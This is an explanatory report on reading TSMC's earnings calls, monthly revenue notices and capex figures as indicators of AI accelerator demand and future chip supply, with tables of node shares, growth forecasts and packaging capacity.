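# TSMC's quarterly earnings calls as an indicator of AI chip demand

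## What does TSMC report each quarter, and why does it matter for AI?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and it makes most of the world's advanced *AI accelerators*, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. Each quarter, TSMC publishes its results and holds an earnings call, where its managers discuss them, forecast the next quarter's revenue and take questions from financial analysts. Investors use the calls to help value the company. The calls also interest people who forecast AI progress, because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI and TSMC's output limits how much new computing power anyone can install.

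### From a chip order to a data centre

*TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026) describes the foundry model, in which customers design chips and TSMC manufactures them. TSMC therefore earns money whichever designer wins a given market, and its revenue follows total demand for advanced chips more closely than any single brand's sales.

To build a new accelerator, a company such as Nvidia first chooses a *node*, a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's main advanced nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2, or 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometre. The numbers once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor and are now only labels, but each new node still fits more transistors into the same area and lets them run faster or on less power. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the official transcript of the July call, gives figures for A14, the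 node after N2. A14 should run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more density. Choosing a node also commits the customer to a manufacturer for years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts on that call that the customer has to learn the technology, try it out on test chips and prepare capacity with the foundry, which takes about five years.

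TSMC then spends months building the circuits layer by layer on *wafers*, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. One wafer holds a few dozen of the largest AI processors.

A processor is of little use for AI without a lot of fast memory very close by. *Advanced packaging* connects the two by joining several chips into one unit after the wafers are finished. TSMC's main method is *CoWoS* (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which places processors and stacks of memory side by side on a thin connecting layer with very dense wiring. The whole assembly sits on a substrate that links it to the circuit board. CoWoS also makes bigger processors possible. The machines that print chips can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, so a designer who wants a processor larger than that has to join several smaller ones. In October 2026, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*, Wei said that TSMC was already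 mass-producing packages five times that size and was developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. The memory comes from other companies, such as SK Hynix, whose sales do not appear in TSMC's revenue.

The finished accelerators go to contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai (Foxconn), which mount them on boards and build them into racks with CPUs (general-purpose processors), network equipment and cooling. The racks then go to a *cloud provider*, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that runs very large data centres. The cloud provider is usually the customer of TSMC's customer, and it can switch the racks on only when the building and the electricity are ready.

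TSMC is near the start of this chain, so its wafer orders rise before server sales and working data-centre capacity do. According to the July transcript, developing a technology and a product, preparing the factories and reaching high volume takes more than five years, so TSMC knows its customers' product roadmaps and production plans several years ahead. It also talks directly to the cloud providers. In July, Wei said TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October, according to the remarks that 张 translated, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States.

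Wei said in July that he believed every customer, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Chief executives plan aggressively, so TSMC has to judge how much of its customers' combined demand will materialise before it spends money on factories.

TSMC's figures also cover an unusually broad share of AI chip demand. On the October call, Wei said that nearly all AI companies work with TSMC, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. The claim is TSMC's own, but its customer list supports it, since the company makes Nvidia's accelerators and AMD's server processors. The main gap is China. US export rules bar TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, so its figures don't include demand for them.

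### The call

The calls take place in January, April, July and October, about two weeks after the quarter ends. Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, hosts them. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, presents the results and then gives *guidance*, the company's own forecast. For the coming quarter, he gives ranges for revenue and two profit margins, and the exchange rate used to calculate them. He also covers the year's budget for factories and equipment.

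Wei, who has also been chairman since 2024, speaks next. He gives the outlook for demand, a full-year growth forecast, and news of factories and process nodes. He repeats much of the wording each quarter, which makes changes easy to spot. In July he expected 2026 revenue to grow "slightly above 40%" in US dollars, and in October he raised that to about 44%.

Analysts, most of them from banks, then ask questions. Eleven spoke in July, some in the room and some by phone, including analysts from UBS, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Su limits each analyst to two questions at a time and restates every question before Huang or Wei replies. TSMC posts an official transcript about a day later.

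This part of the call is the least scripted, and even a refusal to answer can be useful. In July, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how the outlook differed between GPUs (the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI), other accelerators and CPUs. Wei declined to give a number. He said they all use the same leading-edge technologies, and TSMC works with its customers to divide the available wafers among them. The mix of chips TSMC ships therefore depends partly on how it allocates scarce capacity, which makes it an unreliable guide to which chips customers want most.

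### The monthly revenue reports

TSMC also publishes its revenue in a short notice every month, around the tenth. For August 2026, TSMC (2026) announced net revenue of about NT$514.81 billion (New Taiwan dollars), up 10.1% from July and 53.3% from August 2025, along with the total for the year so far. The notices include no breakdown by product, customer or node and no comment on demand, so they cannot show whether growth came from accelerators or from phones.

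TSMC's monthly reports make its quarterly revenue known before the earnings call. The company released its September revenue on 8 October, a week before the third-quarter call, completing the figures for the quarter. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, gave the total as NT$1,494.24 billion, about 2.3% above the average forecast of 19 analysts. The call then added the profit, the breakdown of revenue, the guidance and Wei's account of demand.

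TSMC reports monthly revenue in NT dollars but gives its revenue guidance in US dollars, so changes in the exchange rate can make the monthly figures misleading. Third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% on the year in NT dollars but 41.2% in US dollars. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) attributes the gap to currency movements. The two sets of figures imply that a US dollar bought about NT$29.9 in the third quarter of 2025 and about NT$32.0 a year later. The US dollar growth rate is the better measure of chip demand because the NT dollar rate counts the weaker currency as growth.

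### Reading the figures of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, TSMC reported revenue of $46.7 billion for July to September, above the $44.6 to $45.8 billion it had forecast in July. The total covers everything TSMC sells, including chips for cars and household electronics. TSMC's production capacity also limited it. Wei said on the call that demand still exceeded supply by a large margin. In a shortage like this, revenue grows only as fast as new capacity and higher prices allow, while demand can grow much faster.

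TSMC divides its revenue by use into categories it calls platforms. In the third quarter, *high-performance computing* (HPC) accounted for 68%, smartphones for 21%, connected devices and cars for 4% each, and consumer electronics for 1%. HPC revenue was therefore about $31.8 billion, up from $26.5 billion in the second quarter, when HPC was 66% of a smaller total.

TSMC's HPC figure includes AI accelerators, but also processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, as well as networking chips. The 68% is therefore an upper limit on the accelerators' share of revenue, and the actual share may be much lower. Growth in HPC doesn't necessarily reflect demand for accelerators either, since it could come from AMD's server CPUs as well as Nvidia's accelerators.

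It is unclear exactly which chips count as AI demand. In October Wei named two sources of growth besides accelerators: networking chips, and CPUs for agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Both go into AI data centres. AI also creates demand for chips made with older technology. In July Wei said power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. TSMC makes these chips on nodes such as 90 nanometre, several generations behind the ones that attract attention.

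TSMC also reports each node's share of *wafer revenue*. This excludes packaging and other services, so N3's 33% is a share of a smaller total than the $46.7 billion. The table compares the October figures with those of the previous quarter and those TSMC (2025) published a year earlier.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn |
| N2, share of wafer revenue | – | 3% | 8% |
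| N3 | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| All nodes of 7 nm and below | 74% | 77% | 79% |

AI accelerators need advanced nodes, so growing AI demand should produce a shift towards N3 and N2. But phones need these nodes too. N2's share rose from 3% to 8% in the quarter in which Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro, and 권 notes that the phone's main processor is a 2-nanometre chip. Wei attributes the demand for N2 to smartphones as well as to HPC and AI, so the 8% does not measure AI demand alone. N3 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since Apple used it for earlier iPhone processors.

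N5's sales grew from about $12.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $13.1 billion a year later. Its share of wafer revenue still fell, because N3's sales roughly doubled over the same period, from about $7.6 billion to $15.4 billion. These dollar amounts are all somewhat too high because they are calculated from total revenue rather than wafer revenue. TSMC is also converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, so the shares depend on its factory decisions as well as its customers' orders. The 79% in the last row is a share of TSMC's own sales, not of the world's advanced chips.

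TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is a limited indicator of AI demand because it can fall even when demand has not weakened. It slipped from 67.7% to 66.4% in a quarter of record sales. Huang attributed the drop to the cost of starting up N2 production. Foreign factories and the exchange rate also affect the margin.

For the fourth quarter, Huang forecast revenue of $52.3 to $54.3 billion. The midpoint, $53.3 billion, is 14% above the third quarter, 58% above the fourth quarter of 2025 and, according to 张, about 6% above the $50.35 billion the market had expected. This may be the most useful number on the call for an outside observer, because it forecasts a fixed period and can soon be checked against the monthly revenue reports. The first of these came out on 10 November. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) reported October revenue of NT$586.89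 billion, the highest for any month so far. At TSMC's assumed exchange rate, fourth-quarter revenue would reach the top of the forecast range even if November and December were each almost 3% below October.

TSMC does not split its revenue guidance by platform, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the expected $6.6 billion increase over the third quarter will come from AI accelerators. The fourth quarter is also iPhone season, and 黃 credits the October record to Apple's orders as well as to AI chips.

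## How fast does TSMC expect AI accelerator revenue to grow, and on what basis?

TSMC's quarterly figures don't show revenue from AI accelerators. About once a year, usually in January, the company gives accelerators' share of its annual revenue in rounded terms such as "high-teens percent", and forecasts their revenue growth over about five years. The forecast is a *compound annual growth rate* (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to an end value. These are the only official numbers that separate accelerators from the rest of HPC, so analysts ask about them on most calls.

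### The forecast since 2023

| Call | What it covers | Growth | Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Server AI processors | Close to 50% a year | Next five years | About 6%, rising to low teens |
| April 2024 | Server AI processors | 50% a year | Next five years | Low teens in 2024, above 20% by 2028 |
| October 2024 | Server AI processors | More than triple | 2024 | Mid-teens in 2024 |
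| January 2025 | AI accelerators | Mid-40s % a year, doubling in 2025 | 2024–2029 | Close to mid-teens in 2024 |
| October 2025 | AI accelerators | "A little bit better" than mid-40s | 2024–2029 | – |
| January 2026 | AI accelerators | Mid-to-high 50s % a year | 2024–2029 | High teens in 2025 |
| April 2026 | AI accelerators | Towards the higher 50s | 2024–2029 | – |
| July 2026 | AI accelerators | "Stronger", no number | – | – |
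| October 2026 | AI accelerators | Earlier estimate may be conservative | To 2029 | – |

On the same call as its July 2023 forecast, TSMC cut its outlook for total revenue that year to a fall of about 10%, because customers for phones, PCs and other products were still working through unsold stock. AI was 6% of revenue, too small a share to offset the decline in those products.

In January 2025, TSMC lowered the growth rate in the table from 50% to the mid-40s, but the implied revenue for 2028 nearly doubled because the new rate applied to a larger base. The earlier forecast started from 6% of 2023 revenue, or about $4 billion, which would reach roughly $32 billion in 2028 at 50% a year. The new forecast started from about $13 billion in 2024, which would reach $57 billion in 2028 at 45% a year.

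The 2023 forecast was far too low. It implied about $9 billion of AI revenue in 2025, and TSMC reported more than twice that, using a definition that excludes CPUs. AI passed a low-teens share of revenue in 2024, though TSMC had expected that to take five years.

In October 2025, Wei said AI demand was stronger than he had thought three months earlier and called the numbers "insane," but he left the new forecast for January (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). TSMC then raised its forecast to the mid-to-high 50s percent (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

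TSMC last gave a number for expected growth in AI accelerator revenue in April 2026, when Wei put the rate "toward higher 50s" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). On the July call, he said the rate was higher than before but declined to give it because it kept increasing. In October, he said the earlier estimate might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). Neither remark indicates how much higher the rate is. Both would fit a true rate of 60% or 80%, and nobody will be able to check them against results.

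### What counts as an AI accelerator

Until the end of 2024, TSMC forecast revenue from *server AI processors*, which it defined as GPUs, other AI accelerators and CPUs that train or run AI models in servers. In January 2025 it switched to *AI accelerators*, which it defined as GPUs, custom AI chips (ASICs, designed by a company for its own workloads) and controllers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor) that are used to train or run AI models in data centres. The new definition dropped CPUs and added HBM controllers, so the 6% figure for 2023 and the high-teens figure for 2025 are not strictly comparable.

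HPC made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and accelerators made up 17 to 19%, so accelerators accounted for only about 30% of HPC revenue. Even analysts can overestimate accelerators' share of total revenue. In October 2025, for example, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked TSMC whether AI would end the year close to 30% of revenue.

TSMC's definition of AI accelerator revenue excludes CPUs, which mattered little while they played a minor part in AI servers. AI agents have made CPUs more important, because an agent runs programs, searches and handles files between its calls to the model, and CPUs do much of this work. On the April 2026 call, Charles Shi of Needham asked whether TSMC would add CPUs to its definition and restate the past figures. Wei replied that TSMC could not tell a CPU for an AI server from one for a conventional server, but that it might include CPUs "someday later".

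The accelerator forecast therefore understates growth in AI demand when the use of AI agents spreads. Accelerator revenue could even grow more slowly while AI demand rises, because each wafer that TSMC moves from GPUs to server CPUs reduces it.

### What the growth rates imply

TSMC's revenue was about $90 billion in 2024. A share "close to mid-teens" puts accelerators at about $13 billion. Revenue in 2029 is then 13 × (1 + *g*)⁵, where *g* is the yearly growth rate:

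| Growth per year | Multiple after five years | Accelerator revenue in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.4 | $83bn |
| 55% | 8.9 | $116bn |
| 58% | 9.8 | $128bn |

These amounts depend heavily on how "mid-to-high 50s" is interpreted. Both 55% and 58% fit the phrase, but the higher growth rate gives $12 billion more accelerator revenue in 2029, almost as much as the total for 2024.

In January 2026, TSMC also raised its forecast for total revenue growth between 2024 and 2029, from close to 20% a year to close to 25%. At 25% a year, revenue would reach about $275 billion in 2029. Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, to $122 billion. If it grows 44% in 2026, to $176 billion, it would need to grow only 16% a year after that to reach $275 billion. When TSMC made the forecast, it expected growth of close to 30% in 2026, which would have left about 20% a year for the remaining three years.

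A slowdown to 16% is hard to reconcile with the accelerator forecast. If accelerator revenue grows 55% in 2026, to about $34 billion, and reaches $116 billion in 2029, accelerators would account for $82 billion of the $99 billion in revenue that TSMC would add between 2026 and 2029. Revenue from all its other products would grow only about 4% a year, after growing roughly 30% in 2025. But Wei has said he expects all four of the main platforms to contribute to growth, and server CPUs and networking chips are among the products in shortest supply.

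Huang told analysts in April that revenue should grow faster than capital spending over the next several years, and he expects that spending to rise significantly. His remarks also suggest that the 25% is an outdated floor that TSMC has not yet replaced, rather than a forecast of a slowdown after 2026.

### Did accelerator revenue double in 2025?

In January 2025, TSMC forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would double that year. This is the most precise of its AI forecasts for periods that have already ended, although TSMC's rounding makes the result inexact.

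If "close to mid-teens" means 13 to 15% of 2024 revenue and "high-teens" means 17 to 19% of 2025's $122 billion, accelerator revenue rose from between $11.7 and $13.5 billion in 2024 to between $20.7 and $23.2 billion in 2025. That is growth of 54 to 98%, or about 75% using the midpoints of 14% and 18%.

TSMC therefore probably missed the forecast. Doubling from a base of $13 billion would have meant $26 billion, or 21% of revenue, which is above the high teens. Revenue comes close to doubling only at the most favourable ends of both ranges.

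Weak demand is an unlikely reason, since Wei said in October 2025 that demand had exceeded his expectations and that capacity for both wafers and packaging was very tight. More probably, TSMC could not make as many accelerators as it had planned, or its other products grew so fast that they held down accelerators' share of revenue, though that would not explain a shortfall in dollars. A one-year forecast of accelerator revenue depends on how much TSMC can produce as well as on customer demand.

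Growth of 75% in one year is still well ahead of the five-year path, which requires accelerator revenue to grow about 52% a year from about $22 billion in 2025 to reach $116 billion in 2029.

### The record of the full-year forecasts

TSMC has been forecasting total revenue for longer than AI accelerator revenue. Each January it forecasts the year's growth in US dollar terms, then revises the forecast.

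| Year | First forecast, in January | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Slight growth | –9% |
| 2024 | Low-to-mid 20s % | 30% |
| 2025 | Close to mid-20s % | 35.9% |
| 2026 | Close to 30% | About 44% (October forecast) |

Wei told analysts in January 2026, "We used to be conservative, you know that." TSMC's forecasts over the last three years fit that description, but it began 2023 too optimistic and had to cut its forecast twice. Its first forecasts were too low when demand was rising and too high when customers were reducing stocks, so the recent forecast increases are little guide to how early TSMC would notice a downturn.

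TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from close to 30% in January to above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. The October increase was the third of the year (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*), but TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

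The October figure adds almost no information to TSMC's results and quarterly guidance. TSMC had reported revenue of $122.8 billion for the first three quarters, and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter guidance was $53.3 billion, for a total of $176.1 billion, 44% more than in 2025. July's figure was more useful. Combined with two quarters of results and guidance for the third, growth of 40% implied revenue of at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, three months before TSMC gave guidance for that quarter.

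The increase from 30% to 44% is worth about $17 billion, and new factories explain little of it. Wei had said in January that the year's investment would add "almost none" to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, since a factory takes two to three years to build. For those two years, TSMC was relying on its existing factories to produce more wafers. Higher prices also contribute. Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated on the January call that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. The higher forecast is therefore better evidence about supply and prices than about demand.

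### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC estimates demand in two ways. In *bottom-up* planning, it adds up what its more than 500 customers say they will need. In *top-down* planning, it starts from the size of the whole market, such as how much AI computing the world is likely to buy, and works out how many chips this requires. The two estimates should roughly agree before TSMC builds capacity.

Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC used to talk only to its customers and do its own study. For AI, it now also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud providers, about how they use AI in products such as search engines and social media. He said this was because AI was at an early stage and it was "very hard to make right forecast".

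TSMC's forecast and Nvidia's may largely be the same forecast, so an outsider should not count them as separate evidence. In the same call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs compared TSMC's mid-40s forecast with one by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of $3 to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2030. From about $600 billion in 2025, this means growth of 38 to 46% a year. Wei then said that TSMC's forecast was in line with the views of its major customers.

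Lu also asked why TSMC expected so much less growth than AI use seemed to indicate. The number of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than 45% a year. Wei agreed and said that better chips handle more tokens for the same money. In January 2026, Lu asked how many tokens and how much electrical power the new forecast assumed. Wei said he had lost track. TSMC evidently does not calculate its forecast from AI use, so a jump in token numbers alone is not a reason to expect a higher forecast.

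TSMC also checks whether cloud providers have the money and electricity to use its chips. Before the January 2026 call, Wei spent three to four months talking to customers and to all the cloud providers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow, and he looked at their finances. "They are very rich," he said. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether data centres would have enough electricity, Wei replied that one cloud provider had told him it began planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. He said TSMC also looks at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

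A cloud provider that wants more chips has a strong incentive to tell TSMC that chips are its only constraint. Site inspections are better evidence, because construction progress is hard to exaggerate. In 张's translation of the October 2026 remarks, Wei reports good results from the visits that TSMC's teams had begun making to American sites. But data centres under construction today will need their chips within a year or two, while the factories TSMC is starting to build will deliver most of their output in 2028 and later. Few of the data centres that will need chips in those years can be inspected yet.

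### Bubble fears and inflated orders

Hariharan raised the fear of an AI bubble in January 2026. Wei said he was "very nervous" too, because TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion in a year and a mistake would be a disaster. But he concluded that AI demand was real, citing the cloud providers' results and a 1 or 2% improvement in productivity from using AI in TSMC's own factories. Asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know.

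His evidence is strongest for the large cloud providers, which can pay for chips out of profits from other businesses, and weaker for young AI companies that depend on investors. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that buy AI computing, or lending to them. This can inflate demand. A chip designer funds an AI company, which spends the money on that designer's chips, and the designer then orders more wafers. These are real orders, but they depend on the designer continuing to fund its customer.

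Wei replied that every company has its own strategy and that TSMC does not finance buyers. TSMC therefore avoids losses on such loans, but it could still lose the orders. He did not say whether TSMC gives less weight to demand that its customers have financed. Fontanelli also asked about the growing dependence on the five largest customers. Wei was unconcerned because many new companies were entering the AI industry, although these companies are also the most likely to need outside financing.

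In a shortage, a customer that expects to receive only part of its order may ask for more than it needs. Two chip designers may also both plan to supply the same data centre. Wei called customers' combined forecasts "not a truth", and TSMC discounts them. But he admitted that TSMC's judgement "might not be correct", and he has never said how large the discount is.

Outsiders cannot measure how inflated the orders are while the shortage lasts, because TSMC sells everything it makes either way. 郑 reported that in October customers were still raising their requests as TSMC expanded, and that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. Both real growth in demand and customers over-ordering to secure supply would produce this pattern.

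Chen returned to the subject on that call, asking about recent funding problems, power and the risk of overbuilding. TSMC said it was planning cautiously for 2027 because of rising component prices and the wider economy, concerns it linked to consumer products. It remained confident about AI. Wei had been more careful about timing in July, when he predicted very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 and added, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." The growth forecast is a five-year CAGR, which fixes only the start and end values, so accelerator revenue could fall for a year and still reach the 2029 figure.

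## What do the packaging and spending figures say about future supply?

TSMC has been unable to meet demand for AI chips since 2023, so forecasters also study the calls for signs of when supply will catch up. They look mainly at its statements about CoWoS, the packaging step where the shortage began, and at its *capital expenditure* (capex), the money it spends on factories and equipment.

### The moving date

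In July 2023, Wei said that TSMC could make enough wafers for AI processors but could not package them all. TSMC planned to roughly double its CoWoS packaging capacity, and Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. TSMC has since postponed that date several times.

| Call | Capacity | When supply might catch up |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CoWoS to roughly double | Towards the end of 2024 |
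| January 2024 | Doubling CoWoS in 2024 will not be enough | Shortage likely to last into 2025 |
| July 2024 | CoWoS still expanding | Tight through 2025, perhaps easing in 2026 |
| October 2024 | CoWoS more than doubled in 2024, to double again in 2025 | Still not enough |
| January 2026 | New factories under way | Gap may narrow in 2028–2029 |
| April 2026 | Three more N3 factories | 2027 also very tight |
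| July 2026 | Larger investment budget | No date, gap "very big" |
| October 2026 | A further N3 factory | 2027 tighter than 2026 |

TSMC says it expanded CoWoS as fast as it had promised. Outsiders cannot check this precisely, because TSMC does not give its CoWoS capacity in wafers on the calls. It underestimated demand, which grew faster than the new capacity.

The dates in the table refer to two different shortages. Those given in 2023 and 2024 are about packaging. In January 2026, Wei answered a question about AI chip supply in general by discussing how long it takes to build wafer factories. He hoped only that the gap would narrow, not close, by 2028 or 2029. The date therefore moved from 2024 to 2028–2029 partly because packaging recovered late and partly because of a wafer shortage that did not exist in 2023.

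A wafer shortage takes longer to fix than a packaging shortage. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the lead time for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, while a wafer factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC could double its packaging capacity within a year of deciding to, but not its N3 wafer capacity.

박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that in October 2026 TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customers kept raising their requests. This is hard to fully reconcile with the uncertainty about the gap that 郑 reported from the same call, but both accounts rule out an early return to balance.

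TSMC has never put a number on the gap between demand and supply, and Wei's descriptions are too vague to replace one. At a news conference in June 2026, he called supply "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), and six weeks later he called the gap very big. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a figure.

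### From packaging to wafers

Nvidia built its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators on versions of N5. Its next generation, Rubin, uses N3, and other AI chip designers have also moved to N3. They now compete for N3 wafers with phone makers and with makers of high-bandwidth memory, who use N3 for some of the base chips in their memory stacks.

By January 2026, Wei was calling TSMC's wafer supply the bottleneck for AI. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported simultaneous shortages of N3, N2 and CoWoS. Nvidia and Apple still took most of the capacity, while Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, was getting more N3 wafers than before.

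A change in TSMC's investment policy is the best evidence that it expects the N3 shortage to last. Once a node reaches its planned size, TSMC normally stops adding capacity and invests in the next one. In April 2026, it said it would instead equip three more factories for N3, which had been in production since late 2022. Wei gave AI as the reason. The factories are a much costlier commitment than a forecast, because TSMC will be paying for them long after 2027 even if the demand doesn't appear.

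### Why Wei welcomed Intel's packaging

Intel sells a competing packaging method called EMIB, which joins chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of placing them all on one large connecting layer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. In April, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said some AI customers were considering EMIB because it suits very large designs.

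When Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked in July about EMIB-T, Intel's packaging technology, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He hoped EMIB-T would succeed and meet some of the demand. Chip designers have little use for wafers they can't get packaged, so more packaging capacity at Intel would let them buy more wafers from TSMC, which earns most of its revenue from wafers.

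This answer makes sense only if packaging was still limiting some customers in mid-2026. If wafers had been the only limit, TSMC would have sold all of them anyway and gained nothing from Intel's help. Wei's January remark about wafers and his July remark about packaging can both be true if different customers face different limits.

Wei also had a reason to sound relaxed about Intel. Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether Intel could use packaging to win wafer orders too. Wei replied that the two businesses are separate, and that if they weren't, the packaging company ASE would already be competing with TSMC in wafers. The comparison is weak, because ASE doesn't make advanced wafers and Intel does. By October his tone had changed, at least about capacity in general. In the transcript 张 published, he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

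In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders moving to other foundries and to packaging and testing companies because of the shortage. If EMIB-T works in large volumes, CoWoS capacity will no longer limit how many accelerators can be made from TSMC's wafers, so slower growth in TSMC's packaging business would be weak evidence of slower growth in AI chips.

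### Packaging's share of revenue

Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and in January 2026 TSMC expected a share in the low teens for the year. The company corrected the last two figures after the call, so the official transcript is a safer source for them than notes taken live.

Packaging revenue rose roughly 70% in 2025, from about $7 billion to a little over $12 billion. Accelerator revenue grew at a similar rate, about 75%, as one would expect if most of the new packaging capacity went to accelerators. If "low teens" means 12 to 13% of revenue, packaging would bring in $21 to $23 billion in 2026 on TSMC's current revenue forecast.

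Packaging revenue can also grow without more accelerators. Designers are putting more silicon and memory into each package, and a larger package uses more of a CoWoS wafer. Doubling CoWoS capacity therefore yields less than twice as many packages, though each holds a more powerful processor.

### The capex record

Each January, TSMC announces a capex budget for the year, and it usually narrows or changes the range on later calls.

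| Year | Guidance in January | Last guidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32–36bn | About $32bn | About $30bn |
| 2024 | $28–32bn | Slightly above $30bn | $29.8bn |
| 2025 | $38–42bn | $40–42bn | $40.9bn |
| 2026 | $52–56bn | $60–64bn | $40.6bn by September |

TSMC's capex was a misleading guide to AI demand in the first two years of the boom. The company spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years. It therefore averaged about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, more than it spent in either 2023 or 2024. Capex fell with the slump in phones and PCs, even though Nvidia's customers were already waiting for accelerators.

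TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024 also helps to explain the wafer shortage, because factories started then would have been adding output in 2026.

In April, TSMC pointed to the high end of its 2026 budget range of $52 to $56 billion, and in July it raised the range to $60 to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan reported in October that the budget was unchanged. This is consistent with the higher revenue forecast, because revenue in 2026 depends on factories that TSMC paid for in earlier years.

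Capex would rise 52% in 2026 at the midpoint of $62 billion, faster than the 44% TSMC expects for revenue. Huang's April forecast that revenue would outgrow capex is therefore unlikely to hold for 2026, although it may hold over a longer period.

TSMC's capital spending was $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, a total of $40.6 billion. To stay within its full-year range of $60 to $64 billion, it must spend $19.4 to $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is 41 to 70% more than in the third.

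A jump of this size is plausible because Huang repeated the budget in mid-October, when he would have known most of the delivery dates for the rest of the year. But TSMC finished 2023 and 2024 slightly below its last guidance for each year. If it reports less than $60 billion in January 2027, late machines would be a more likely cause than weak demand. In July, Huang foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans, but in October he described the supply of equipment as tight.

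### Plans beyond 2026

In 2021, TSMC announced $100 billion of capex over three years. Analysts asked for a new three-year figure in January, April and July 2026, and Huang refused each time. He said only that capex over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the last three, and in July he changed this to "even more significantly higher."

TSMC could easily keep that promise. If it spends $62 billion in 2026, it needs to spend a combined $39 billion in 2027 and 2028 to match the old total of $101 billion. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs suggested $200 billion for the three years. Reaching that figure would now require $69 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, only 11% more than in 2026.

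TSMC's announced US investments are even less useful for forecasting supply. In July, it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. When analysts asked about timing, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC can slow these projects if AI demand weakens, whereas it has already spent most of its 2026 budget.

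Some of the increase in capex may also be meant to protect TSMC's market share, which would make it a less direct measure of expected demand. In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether TSMC might spend more to keep customers from going elsewhere, and Wei answered that it builds to meet its customers' demand, not because of competitors. But in July, he told Hariharan that TSMC considers the competition every time it thinks about business.

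### What the budget pays for

TSMC gives the same rough split of its capex on most calls. For the current budget, TSMC expects to spend:

| Use | Share | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nodes | 70–80% | $42–51bn |
| Specialty technologies | About 10% | About $6bn |
| Advanced packaging, testing, masks and other items | 10–20% | $6–13bn |

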